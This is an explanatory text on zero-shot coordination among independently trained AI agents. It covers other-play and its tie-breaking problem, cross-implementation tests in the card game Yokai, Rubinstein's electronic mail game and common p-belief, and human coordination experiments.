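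Two agents play two rounds with two levers. In each round they earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each agent sees which lever the other pulled. The table shows the rewards for one round in the true environment and in a copy where agent 2's lever numbers are swapped.

| Numbers pulled | Reward in the true environment | Reward in the copy |
|---|---|---|
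| 1 and 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | −1 |

A designer with this copy finds that agents succeed by pulling levers with different numbers. It is still the same game, and every policy in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same return.

In the first round nothing distinguishes the levers, so the agents pull at random and match half the time. If they match, both can pull the same lever again in the second round, a plan called "repeat" here. Since there are only two levers, they also both know which one they did not pull, so both can move to that one instead, a plan called "switch". Either plan guarantees a second match if both agents follow it.

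If the agents miss each other in the first round, neither plan helps. Nothing sets one agent apart from the other, so both return to their own first lever with the same probability p. They match if exactly one of them does so, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected reward is

2p(1 − p) − [p² + (1 − p)²] = −(1 − 2p)².

This is never more than 0, and it reaches 0 at p = ½, so the agents should pick at random again. Two "repeat" agents, or two "switch" agents, therefore earn

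½(1 + 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = ½.

The first bracket covers a match in the first round, and the second covers a miss. No policy can earn more under other-play, because the outcome of the first round depends on chance, 1 is the highest possible reward after a match, and 0 is the best the agents can expect after a miss.

If a "repeat" agent meets a "switch" agent, they still match half the time in the first round. But after a match, one stays and the other leaves, so they are certain to miss in the second round:

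½(1 − 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = −½.

| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent repeats** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Agent switches** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Other-play cannot choose between the two plans because relabelling never turns one into the other. A symmetry of this game renames the levers for the whole episode, so an agent that pulled lever 1 twice now pulls lever 2 twice, which is still repeating. During training, a "repeat" policy is therefore paired only with relabelled versions of itself, which also repeat, and it scores ½. The same is true of "switch". Both plans get the top score, and training never pairs one with the other.

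Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies on this game with other-play, and the policies split almost evenly between the two plans, 163 to 157. Policies from separate runs scored an average of −0.03 together, close to the 0 that an even split predicts. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain why plain other-play scores over eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi. If so, longer or better training would not close the gap. The Hanabi code in which a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card" fits this explanation.

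The tie occurs only when there are exactly two levers. With ten levers, "the other lever" could be any of nine, so agents that have matched can be sure of matching again only if they repeat their choice. Other-play then has a single best solution, and it is sensible.

One way to try to remove the tie is to count more relabellings as symmetries. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten did this in their general theory of how to choose among equilibria (1988), which lets a symmetry rename the actions in each round separately. Renaming the actions in the second round alone turns "repeat" into "switch", so neither plan can be the solution. But this approach also rules out "repeat" in the ten-lever version, where the agents would have to pull at random in both rounds. By the same arithmetic as above, they would earn −1.6 on average, compared with −0.7 if they repeat after a match and,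 after a miss, choose between the two levers already pulled. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that this approach recognises too many symmetries and other-play too few, and they leave open whether an intermediate notion of symmetry would avoid both problems.

### Breaking ties with a shared hash function

Their proposed fix is other-play with tie-breaking. The designers agree in advance on a function that assigns every policy a number, and each then chooses the other-play solution with the highest number. The function must assign equivalent policies the same number in every relabelled copy of the environment, and it must assign different numbers to policies that are not equivalent.

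In practice, the function is a hash, a calculation that turns a piece of data into an arbitrary but repeatable number. Each designer does the following.

1. Train K policies with other-play, each from a different random seed.
2. Play 2,048 episodes with each policy under scrambled labels, and rewrite the records without names. The first lever to appear becomes 0 and the next new one becomes 1.
3. Feed each record into a small neural network with random weights. Nobody trains this network, but both designers generate its weights from the same seed and so have identical copies.
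4. Average the network's outputs for each policy, counting every record with the agents in both orders, and keep the policy with the highest average.

In the two-lever game, a match followed by a repeat becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, whichever lever the agents pulled, and a match followed by a switch becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. The records after a miss look alike for both plans. The choice between "repeat" and "switch" therefore depends only on which of these two strings the network gives the higher number, and that string is the same for both designers.

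Sharing a training seed instead would not work. New labels change the data the learning algorithm receives, which probably has the same effect as drawing a new seed, so two designers with the same seed but different labels could still end up with different plans.

Tie-breaking gives the designers the highest payoff that any shared rule can reach in this game. Because the names are random, each agent in effect plays a random relabelling of its trained policy. If both designers use the same rule, the resulting mixture of policies respects all the symmetries of the task, so its return cannot exceed the best other-play score. Other-play with tie-breaking reaches this score because both designers always keep compatible policies. Treutlein and colleagues also prove that no designer gains by switching rules while the others keep this one.

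The cross-play scores from their experiment rise to the predicted maximum of 0.5 as each designer trains more policies to choose from:

| Policies trained per designer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cross-play score | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two policies are too few because a quarter of designers would train two of the kind that the hash ranks lower and have to keep one of them. With eight policies, about one designer in 256 would have this problem.

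### Why the optimal rule fails

Despite this proof, Treutlein and colleagues reject tie-breaking as an answer to zero-shot coordination. Agreeing on the seed of a hash network is much like agreeing to keep right, except that it covers every task at once. They tried 20 seeds, and with 16 the rule selected "switch", although most people would find "repeat" natural. The designers' agents can use the rule to coordinate with each other, but an outsider such as a human partner has no way to guess what they will do.

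Their second objection is that sometimes none of the tied solutions is reasonable. They show this with a three-round game. In the first two rounds the agents again try to match on one of two levers, and a third lever always loses. In the last round only agent 1's choice counts, and it earns 1 by pulling the third lever. This extra job has nothing to do with matching, but it makes the two agents distinguishable. Designers can now specify without any names that after a miss "the agent with the extra job stays and the other moves", or the reverse. Either version guarantees a match in the second round, so the pair earns

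½(1 + 1) + ½(−1 + 1) + 1 = 2.

If both agents pick at random after a miss, the pair earns only 1.5, so every policy that is best under other-play appoints one agent to move, and the choice of agent is arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer the random policy, as in the two-round game. But no optimal rule for the label-free game can learn it, because it scores lower, and tie-breaking can only select among policies other-play has already found. Tie-breaking was still a success by the game's own measure, raising the cross-play score in this game from 0.90 to 1.97 with 32 policies per designer.

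The first objection is weaker in some settings. An industry body could publish one hash function for all manufacturers, and their robots would coordinate even on tasks the body had never seen. Designers might also break ties with a preference they probably already share, such as one for simpler behaviour, which would favour "repeat". They could also keep the kind of policy that training produces most often. In the three-round game, 44% of runs produced the same combination (both agents repeat after a match, and agent 2 moves after a miss), and no other combination exceeded 21%. In the two-round game, the split of 163 to 157 is too even for this to work.

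Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose a stricter requirement. Designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not on implementation details such as random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes the algorithm independently and trains an agent on a randomly drawn environment. This rules out the shared hash network, because its weights are an implementation detail.

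They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, and that their new requirement, unlike the label-free game, has no straightforward mathematical form. "Repeat what worked" sounds like an idea and "use seed 7" like a detail, but both are short instructions that two designers could agree on before knowing the task. The difference is that independent designers might arrive at the first without talking to each other. Whether they would depends on who they are, so the distinction can't be defined in terms of the task alone.

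### Twenty-two versions of other-play in Yokai

Researchers can test even a vague requirement by implementing the same idea in several ways and checking whether the resulting agents still work together. Wolski and colleagues did this for other-play and called the measure cross-implementation cross-play. They used Yokai, a cooperative card game that *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) turned into a test for AI agents.

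In Yokai, players must sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour. The original game has 16 cards in four colours, and the test environment also offers a version with nine cards in three colours. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either reveals a hint card or places one on a face-down card. Hint cards can show several colours and, unlike hints in Hanabi, can be false. Once a card has a hint on it, nobody can look at it or move it.

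A player can end the game instead of looking at cards. If every colour is then in one connected group, the team earns 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one revealed but not placed, and 1 for each correct hint, minus 1 for each wrong one. Otherwise, the team scores 0 or less. The best teams stop early, which requires each player to infer colours from the other's moves. For example, if a partner looks at two cards and puts one beside the other, the two cards are probably the same colour.

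Ruhdorfer and colleagues adapted other-play to Yokai by scrambling the colours and rotating the table by quarter-turns, which gives 4! × 4 = 96 relabellings with four colours. Listing every symmetry of such a game is impractical, so they used the two kinds they considered most important. Other-play, off-belief learning and high-entropy training all scored lower in Yokai when agents trained from different seeds played together, although all three do almost equally well in self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. Differences between implementations could therefore show up more clearly in Yokai than in Hanabi.

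Wolski and colleagues started from independent PPO and added other-play. They tried three network designs. Two of them, the GRU and the LSTM, have a memory of earlier turns, and the third does not. They then changed details that often differ between programmers' versions of PPO, including:

- how the initial weights are drawn and how many hidden layers the network has
- whether the learning rate falls during training or stays constant
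- whether the program caps large updates
- how heavily it discounts later rewards
- how many batches it splits its data into

This produced 22 implementations. With eight seeds for each, the team trained 176 policies, at up to nine hours of computing per policy.

They then dropped every implementation with an average self-play score below 5 points, which removed 11 of the 22. Weak agents make cross-play scores hard to interpret. An agent that cannot play Yokai does badly with every partner, so a low score would not be evidence of clashing conventions. Weak agents can also hide a clash, because two agents that have barely learned to play may have no conventions yet. Designers could apply such a filter without contacting one another, because each can measure self-play alone. But the finding applies only to the half of the implementations that passed the filter.

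The 11 remaining implementations, all with GRU or LSTM networks, gave these averages:

| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Both averages are close to the value of one unused hint card. The difference of 0.04 points is well within the margin of error, but the first interval is wide enough that the test could have missed a real gap of about 0.3 points. Wolski and colleagues conclude that, for other-play, the usual test with different seeds of one program is a reasonable substitute for the more resource-intensive test.

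They calculated the intervals with a method from Forkel and colleagues that uses each seed in only one pairing within an implementation. Eight seeds can form 28 pairs, but the results would not be independent because each seed appears in seven pairs. In one implementation, three seeds produced noticeably weaker policies, which would have affected 18 of the 28 pairs.

One team deliberately wrote the 22 implementations as variants, so they may differ less than implementations by teams that never met. For instance, the team did not vary the list of symmetries. Two teams that agreed only on "other-play" could easily choose different lists for Yokai, with one scrambling the colours and the other also rotating the table. The first team's agents could then have conventions about where on the table each colour belongs, which the second team's agents would not share.

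### The entropy setting

The list of variations also omits the entropy coefficient, the setting responsible for the best Hanabi cross-play scores. Wolski and colleagues compared two values, 0.01 and 0.05, in their first round of tests. The higher value gave better self-play with all three network designs, and they did not vary the coefficient further when they generated the other implementations.

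In two-player Hanabi, whether separately trained agents can work together depends on this one number. When Forkel and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.05, without other-play, cross-play scores rose by nine points while self-play scores barely moved. Designers usually tune the program by self-play, so they might well choose 0.01. Filtering out agents with weak self-play would not catch the mistake, because agents trained with either value pass easily. In Yokai, the higher value also improved self-play, so tuning by self-play happened to favor the value that was better for cross-play.

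Forkel and colleagues also paired agents trained with different entropy coefficients, using ten values and four seeds for each. The agents were almost perfectly compatible if both coefficients were high and close together. Designers would therefore not need to agree on an exact number, and it might be enough to share the idea "use a much larger entropy bonus than usual". However, the coefficient needed depends on the network. Networks without memory needed far higher values than LSTMs, probably because an agent that sees only the latest observation has to pack more meaning into each action and so relies more on special codes. Published coefficients also vary widely. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, earlier studies used values from 0.005 to 0.1, while Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play can keep improving up to 0.5.

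The two results are compatible because they concern different games and only one of the methods includes other-play. Together they suggest that a learning rule that is robust to many details can still fail because of one. Nobody has yet run the cross-implementation test with off-belief learning, with a base algorithm other than PPO, or in a second game.

A high entropy bonus does not solve the two-lever game either. Random pulling in both rounds is always a possible end point of training, because if the partner pulls at random, no lever is better than another. Above Forkel and colleagues' entropy threshold, training has only one end point, so it must be random pulling. All runs then agree, but they score 0 instead of the 0.5 they would get if they all chose "repeat".

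All 176 Yokai policies also learned in the same simulator, with the same cards, legal moves and scoring. Under the stricter requirement of Treutlein and colleagues, designers may not share the learning algorithm's code, but both still train in the same environment.

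## Why a commonly known environment is doubtful, and what a near miss costs

Anwar and colleagues also apply the distinction between shared ideas and shared code to the environment. Designers who have never met can share a high-level understanding of a task, but each will write a separate simulator for it. Their agents therefore train on slightly different versions of the task, then act together in a true environment that may match neither version.

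Even one careful designer would struggle to write down the true environment. Anwar and colleagues give the example of an earthquake zone where several manufacturers have sent rescue robots. Nobody can list in advance which floors will hold and which doors will jam. Rewards are also hard to specify. In the corridor, each maker has to decide how much worse a collision is than a short delay, with no reference to consult.

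Sensors are another difficulty. A Dec-POMDP specifies the probability of every sensor reading for every agent, so each maker has to know how well the other maker's robots can see. Self-play doesn't reveal this problem, because the training partner has the same camera. A robot trained this way may rely on a signal, such as edging to one side, that a partner with a narrower view never notices.

Engineers often compensate for inaccurate simulators with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training so that a robot learns to handle a range of conditions. But if both robots in a training pair experience the same variation, neither learns to work with a partner that understands the task differently. Anwar and colleagues knew of no earlier work on this problem, and they proposed studying it through noisy zero-shot coordination, where each agent sees its own imperfect copy of the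 environment.

### Where the assumption holds

In games such as Hanabi and Overcooked, the rules determine everything that can happen. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain why common knowledge is easy to reach in such cases. If everyone reasons correctly from the same list of possible states of the world, then everyone knows anything that is true in every state on the list. Because they know it in every state, everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

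Publishing the environment can bring other tasks close to this. If an industry body released one simulator and every maker trained its robots in it, all the copies would be identical. The simulator could still be wrong about the real world, for instance by making the corridor floor less slippery than it is, but for zero-shot coordination accuracy matters less than agreement between the copies. The robots would all be wrong in the same way, so they might pass each other clumsily while still following compatible plans.

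Morris and Shin's argument does not apply to facts that people learn by measurement, because a measurement can always be wrong. A published simulator can specify the width of a standard corridor but not how dirty the other robot's camera is today.

Some failures that look like evidence against the assumption have a different cause. Suppose two cars from the same company meet in a narrow street and each keeps stopping to let the other through. They run the same software and learned in the same simulator, so they share everything the standard formulation requires and more. They are stuck because nothing determines which goes first, as in the game where two identical agents have to choose different actions. A random delay or a rule based on position would fix this, but a more accurate description of the street would not.

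### The electronic mail game

Since exact common knowledge is rare outside games, designers need to know whether almost common knowledge is good enough. Computer scientists raised this question with the coordinated attack problem, which Morris and Shin retell. Two generals on separate hills win if they attack together and lose if one attacks alone. One of them learns that the enemy is unprepared, but can tell the other only by messengers, who may get lost. If the generals insist on never attacking alone, no number of messages lets them attack.

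That demand for certainty is extreme, and a general might accept a 1% risk. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that coordination can still fail when players only want a good result on average. In a version with round numbers, two players each choose a safe or a risky action. The state is ordinary with probability 0.7 and special with probability 0.3.

| | Ordinary state | Special state |
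|---|---|---|
| Both play safe | 10 each | 0 each |
| One takes the risk alone | −20 for that player, 0 for the other | −20 for that player, 0 for the other |
| Both take the risk | −20 each | 10 each |

Only player 1 sees the state. If it is special, player 1's computer automatically sends player 2 a message. Player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses an action.

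In the special state, the computers send 100 messages on average, so both players usually know the state, know that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels. Yet neither ever takes the risk:

1. In the ordinary state, player 1 plays safe, because the risky action loses 20 whatever player 2 does.
2. If player 2 receives nothing, the state is almost certainly ordinary. The probability is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01), or about 99.6%. Player 2 therefore plays safe.
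3. Suppose player 1 knows the state is special but gets no confirmation. Either the message got lost, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, with probability 1/(2 − 0.01), or about 50.3%, because a confirmation can only get lost if the message arrived. If the message got lost, player 2 plays safe by step 2. Taking the risk therefore earns at most 0.497 × 10 − 0.503 × 20, or about −5.1, while playing safe earns 0. Player 1 plays safe.
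4. Suppose player 2 received the message but heard nothing after confirming it. It is again slightly more likely than not, at about 50.3%, that the confirmation got lost, in which case player 1 plays safe by step 3. Player 2 plays safe too.

The same step applies after any number of confirmations. More reliable messages would not help, because even with a loss rate of one in a million, a player who hears nothing more thinks it slightly more likely than not that their own last message got lost. The ordinary state also does not have to be much more likely than the special one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Morris and Shin show that their version of the argument works even when the special state is nearly certain, as long as messages get lost less often than the ordinary state occurs.

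A later paper, *Faulty Communication*, found that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically and when there are more than two players. Delayed messages can cause the same trouble as lost ones. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, a single message always arrives, either at once or after a short delay, and the generals have no synchronised clocks. They lose more per second by attacking alone than they gain per second by attacking together, so each prefers to start a little late rather than a little early. Each wants to wait until the other has certainly started, and no pair of starting times satisfies both.

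### The same game with a shared reward

Agents in zero-shot coordination share one reward. In Rubinstein's game, each player has their own payoff, and one who plays safe loses nothing when the other takes the risk alone. To give the players a shared reward, we can make both lose 20 after any mismatch and leave the other payoffs unchanged.

Consider the joint policy of acting on the first message. Agent 1 takes the risk whenever the state is special, and agent 2 takes it after receiving at least one message. The expected return is

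0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20) = 9.91.

Perfect information would earn 10, so unreliable messages cost only 0.09. Always playing safe earns 0.7 × 10 = 7.

Acting on the first message is also an equilibrium, meaning neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone. The hardest case is when agent 1 is in the special state and has no confirmation. It thinks there is a 49.7% chance that agent 2 got the message and will take the risk. If agent 1 also takes the risk, it expects about 0.497 × 10 − 0.503 × 20 = −5.1, as before. But playing safe now earns −20 whenever agent 2 takes the risk, or about −9.9 on average, so agent 1 is better off taking the risk. In every other case, each agent is at least 99% sure what its partner will do and loses heavily by not matching it.

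The difference comes from how sure an agent must be that its partner will act. If the partner acts with probability q, taking the risk in the special state earns an average of 10q − 20(1 − q). With separate losses, playing safe earns 0, so the risk is worth taking only if q is above 2/3. With shared losses, playing safe earns an average of −20q, so q only has to be above 2/5. In general, for a gain of M and a loss of L, sharing losses lowers the threshold from L/(L + M) to L/(2L + M), which is always less than one half.

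The induction now runs in the opposite direction. Suppose both agents plan to act only after several confirmations. An agent that is one message short thinks there is a 49.7% chance that its partner has enough. This exceeds 40%, so the agent acts as well. Its partner can then act one message earlier too, and so on until both act on the first message.

Playing safe forever is an equilibrium as well, because an agent whose partner never takes the risk loses 20 by taking it alone. If designer A's agents act on the first message and designer B's always play safe, they do much worse together than either pair does alone:

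| | Agent 2 acts on the first message | Agent 2 always plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts in the special state** | 9.91 | 1.00 |
| **Agent 1 always plays safe** | 1.06 | 7.00 |

Their cross-play score is 1.03. Morris and Shin stress that the paradox requires the generals to have different objectives and to be unable to commit to a plan before the messages go out. Designers who build agents for a shared reward avoid the paradox, because a joint policy that earns the most is always an equilibrium. If one agent could do better by changing its policy alone, the pair would earn more, and the original joint policy would not have been the best. Separate designers still have to select that policy, however.

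Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating a common-payoff game as one planner's problem gives the right value for the best joint action but does not determine what separate learners will choose. Agents that learn independently and with some noise tend to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a game like this, each agent then plays the action that does better against a partner equally likely to choose either action. In the special state, that is the safe action if losses are separate (0 against −5) and the risky action if they are shared (−5 against −10).

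This favours the good policy but does not guarantee that agents will learn it. Since the special state comes up in only 30% of episodes, agents may learn to play safe everywhere before they learn to tell the states apart. If a partner takes the risk less than 40% of the time, playing safe is the better reply, so training can get stuck on the safe policy.

A learning rule that reliably finds the highest return, such as other-play, would select the good policy in both designers' simulators as long as the simulators are similar enough. They can differ a fair amount here, because acting on the first message is the best policy for any loss rate below one third. A designer who wrongly entered 5% or even 20% would still train a compatible agent. A designer who entered 40% would train an agent that always plays safe, and its score with a partner trained on the correct rate would drop to about 1.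 An error therefore has no effect on the score until it changes which policy is best, and then almost all of the score is lost. In the lever game, where nine levers give exactly the same reward, an error of 0.05 in one reward is enough to change the best policy.

### Common p-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposed a graded substitute for common knowledge. An event is common p-belief if each player gives it a probability of at least p, each gives a probability of at least p to all of them doing so, and so on without end. With p = 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

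The definition has infinitely many steps, but Monderer and Samet found an equivalent one that is easy to check. As Kajii and Morris (1997) state it in *Common p-Belief*, an event F is p-evident if, whenever F happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. An event E is common p-belief whenever some p-evident event F happens that makes everyone believe E with probability at least p.

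In the mail game, let F be the event that the first message arrived. When F happens, agent 2 is certain of it. Agent 1 is also certain if it receives a confirmation, and otherwise believes F with probability 49.7%. F is therefore 0.497-evident, and the special state is common 0.497-belief whenever F happens. That is more than the 2/5 that agents with a shared reward need, but less than the 2/3 that Rubinstein's players need.

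Morris and Shin also consider sending one message and no confirmations. Agent 1 is then 99% sure that the message arrived, so the special state is common 0.99-belief whenever the message arrives. Even players with separate losses can now coordinate. The confirmations did harm because players who expect one take its absence as a sign that something went wrong. The number of levels of "I know that you know" reached is thus a poor measure of how close two agents are to common knowledge. In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) found that replacing knowledge with belief gives very different notions depending on the definition of common knowledge one starts from.

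Monderer and Samet's results also show when a near miss is harmless. In a game with finitely many actions, an equilibrium under common knowledge of the payoffs remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are common p-belief, for some p below 1, if every player would do strictly worse by deviating from it. In the mail game with separate losses, p has to be at least 2/3.

For p below one half, there is even a guarantee that does not depend on how the players communicate. If an event has probability 1 − δ, it is common p-belief with probability at least

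1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

At the 2/5 needed with a shared reward, this bound is 1 − 3δ. If the special state had probability 0.95, it would be common 2/5-belief at least 85% of the time under any messaging system. At the probability of 0.3 in the example above, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing and the good policy has to be checked directly.

This guarantee assumes that the players start from the same probabilities. In the mail game, the payoffs, the odds of each state and the loss rate are also common knowledge, and only the state is uncertain. Designers with different simulators may disagree about all of these.

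### Noisy readings and fine-grained choices

Small differences between sensors can rule out common p-belief. In an example from Kajii and Morris, two people each read a number on a circle, such as a compass bearing. Suppose their readings never differ by more than 1 degree, and the event of interest is that the bearing lies outside a 10-degree zone around north. For this to be common 0.9-belief, each person has to be 90% sure that the other's reading is outside the zone, which requires their own reading to be at least 0.8 degrees clear of it. At the next level, each has to be 90% sure that the other is 0.8 degrees clear, which requires another 0.8 degrees. The excluded zone grows this way on both sides, and after a little over 200 levels it covers the whole circle. The event is therefore never common 0.9-belief, even if both people read due south.

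If the readings were identical, the event would be common p-belief for every p whenever it happened. The zone grows by ε(2p − 1) on each side per level, where ε is the largest possible difference between the readings. It therefore does not grow if p is one half or less, which again helps agents with a shared reward. Morris and Shin mention earlier work in which two players each receive a noisy signal of the payoffs, and report that these signals have the same consequences as the endless confirmations.

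The guarantee for finite games also fails when players choose from a continuous range. Morris and Shin imagine two friends who want to meet on a long street, with an open-air bar at point 0 and an indoor restaurant at point 1. Dry and wet weather are equally likely, and both friends prefer the bar when it is dry and the restaurant when it is wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability ε. Each friend's payoff falls by the square of the distance between them and also depends on where the other stands.

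Each friend's best reply is to stand at the average of the other's two possible positions, weighted by how likely each is. With ε = 0.01, a friend who sees dry weather stands 1% of the way from the other's dry spot to their wet spot. The distance between a friend's dry and wet spots is therefore 1 − 2ε = 98% of the distance between the other's. The same holds in reverse, so both distances must be zero. In any equilibrium, the friends ignore the weather and always meet at the same point.

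Here too, the friends can coordinate if they share a reward. If both receive the average of their two payoffs, going to the bar when it seems dry and to the restaurant when it seems wet earns 0.5 − 1.5ε, or 0.485, while ignoring the weather earns 0. The best joint policy therefore earns at least 0.485, and it is an equilibrium, as in any game with a shared reward. Coordination fails in the original example because of the friends' separate payoffs as well as the forecast.

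### How people coordinate with partial knowledge

People face the same problem, but they don't do this arithmetic. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested how much shared knowledge people need before taking a risk together. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

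Participants played a butcher or a baker. Each could work alone for a certain profit or try to make hot dogs together, which paid more only if both tried and the price was high. In the payoff condition that Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, later analysed, working alone earned 1, hot dogs earned 1.1 each at a high price and 0.4 each at a low one, and a player who tried alone got nothing. All participants learned that the price was high, but what they heard about their partner varied. For a baker, the four conditions were:

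- **Private knowledge:** a messenger brings the price and cannot say what the butcher knows.
- **Secondary knowledge:** the butcher knows the price but is not aware that the baker knows it.
- **Tertiary knowledge:** the butcher knows the price and knows that the baker knows it, but is not aware that the baker knows this.
- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker announces the price to everyone.

Thomas summarised the results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). About 15% of participants tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge, 50% when they had shared knowledge and 85% when they had common knowledge. Co-author Steven Pinker gives similar figures of about 10%, just under half and about 90% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

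The middle figure is surprisingly high for these payoffs. A baker should try only if the butcher's chance of trying is above 1/1.1, or 91%. In the secondary condition, the butcher has no reason to think the baker knows the price. If butchers in that position behave like the participants with private knowledge, about 15% try, and a baker who tries earns about 0.17 on average instead of a certain 1. People clearly respond to what others know, but they do not make the choice with the highest expected payoff.

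The loudspeaker's effect may come from the way people reason about public events. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) had participants read stories in which two characters learned of an event, and rate their confidence about what the characters believed. When both characters had witnessed the event openly, confidence was 87.7% that they knew about it and 72.5% for beliefs with six levels of "she knows that he knows". After a public event, 63.3% of participants thought that beliefs of any depth were justified. But 23.3% thought so even when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge, so people sometimes perceive common knowledge that doesn't exist.

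Krafft and colleagues ran no new experiment. They used the data from Thomas and colleagues to compare four models of how people decide:

| Model | When a player tries to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Rational p-belief | If sufficiently sure that the high price is common p-belief, with p set by the payoffs |
| Matched p-belief | With a probability equal to the highest common p-belief the player perceives |
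| Iterated maximisation | If this is the best reply to a partner who reasons one level less deeply |
| Iterated matching | With a probability based on how likely such a partner is to cooperate |

To calculate beliefs, they turned each story into a small probabilistic program. For instance, the messenger visits each player with probability one half, and "not aware" means the player could have found out but, by a coin toss, did not. Their algorithm starts with all states and repeatedly removes those in which some player's belief is weakest, until the remaining states no longer fit what the player has seen. This finds the highest common p-belief without checking every set of states.

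Matched p-belief fitted the data best. It was the only model that predicted equal cooperation with secondary and tertiary knowledge while staying close to the results in the other two conditions. It predicted equal cooperation because common p-belief depends on the weakest link in the chain of beliefs, and secondary and tertiary knowledge each have one equally weak link, though at different levels. Iterated matching came second, but it predicted a difference between secondary and tertiary knowledge that people did not show. The predictions of the two models in which players maximise their payoff were too extreme.

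The evidence for matched p-belief is modest. Krafft and colleagues had only a few data points and no separate data to test the model on. They also set the probability of a high price to 0.25, and interpreted the private condition as they did, partly because these choices improved the fit.

They then simulated a computer agent that assumes its human partner follows matched p-belief and chooses the best reply. They compared it with a bolder agent that tries to cooperate whenever it knows the price is high, and with a more cautious one that also requires the human to know. The bolder agent did well when the risk was low and the cautious one when it was high, while the agent that modeled its partner did well in both cases. It earned less than it would have by always working alone only when the risk was very high. The human choices came from the original experiment, so the simulation assumes that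 people would have made the same choices at every level of risk. Thomas and colleagues found some support for this assumption, because changing the payoffs had made little difference in their two-player games.

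## Levers whose payoffs each agent sees differently

In the ten-lever game, other-play agents both pull the lever that pays 0.9 because it is the only one with a different payoff. This works only if the same lever pays 0.9 in both designers' copies of the game. If designer A's copy has the 0.9 on the lever nearest the door and designer B's has it on the lever nearest the window, the agents always pull different levers and earn 0. Separately trained self-play agents with exact copies of the game earn 0.11.

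Omitting the 0.9 payoff from one copy does similar damage. If B's copy lists all ten levers at 1, B's agent has no reason to prefer any of them and in effect pulls one at random, while A's agent pulls the 0.9 lever. They match one time in ten, for an expected score of 0.09.

Other-play can fail even when the errors are tiny. Suppose both copies have the 0.9 on the right lever, but every reward is off by about a thousandth, with different errors in each copy. No two levers in a copy now pay exactly the same, so other-play has no symmetries to use. It becomes ordinary self-play, and each agent picks the highest-paying lever in its own copy. That lever is equally likely to be any of the nine, so the agents match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. A person who knew that the third decimal was unreliable would treat the nine levers as equal and pull the tenth. To do the same, the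 agents need some description of how wrong their copies may be.

### The problem with private copies

Noisy zero-shot coordination, the variant that Anwar and colleagues proposed, models agents that see the environment differently. The true environment E* is drawn from a distribution P(E) over possible environments, and each agent receives its own copy. Agent A's copy, E_A, comes from A's noise model, P(E_A | E*), which gives the probability of each possible copy given E*. Agent B's copy likewise comes from B's noise model. The agents act together in E*, which neither has seen, and their score is what they earn there.

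The distribution P(E) and both noise models are common knowledge, but the copies are private. Designers share a rough idea of the task and of the errors to expect, but no details. Anwar and colleagues consider this consistent with the original problem. Treutlein and colleagues had similarly compared the agreed learning algorithm to the high-level approach that people share when they must solve a task separately.

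Anwar and colleagues show that the noisy problem is a standard zero-shot coordination problem in a larger Dec-POMDP. The construction makes the true environment part of the hidden state:

| Component | In the larger Dec-POMDP |
|---|---|
| Agents, actions, horizon | As before |
| States | Pairs (s, E) of an ordinary state s and a true environment E |
| Initial state | E comes from P(E), and s from the usual starting distribution |
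| Transitions | s changes by the rules of E, and E stays the same for the whole episode |
| Observations | What the agent would ordinarily observe in E, plus its own copy |
| Reward | Whatever E pays |

The probability of moving from (s, E) to (s′, E′) after joint action a is T_E(s, a, s′) if E′ = E, and 0 otherwise. In a lever game, the hidden state is the list of true payoffs, and each agent privately observes its own list of readings. Agents in a Dec-POMDP already have to act without seeing the state, so existing methods can handle this kind of uncertainty. Every component of the larger problem is common knowledge, as the standard formulation requires.

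Each agent's copy has to stay fixed during an episode. If an agent got a new copy at every step, it could average its readings and recover the true payoffs. In the lever experiments, the agents therefore see their copies only at the first step. When the possible environments have different sets of states, Anwar and colleagues combine all the sets, because using only the true environment's set would reveal which environment it is. With more than two agents, each gets its own copy.

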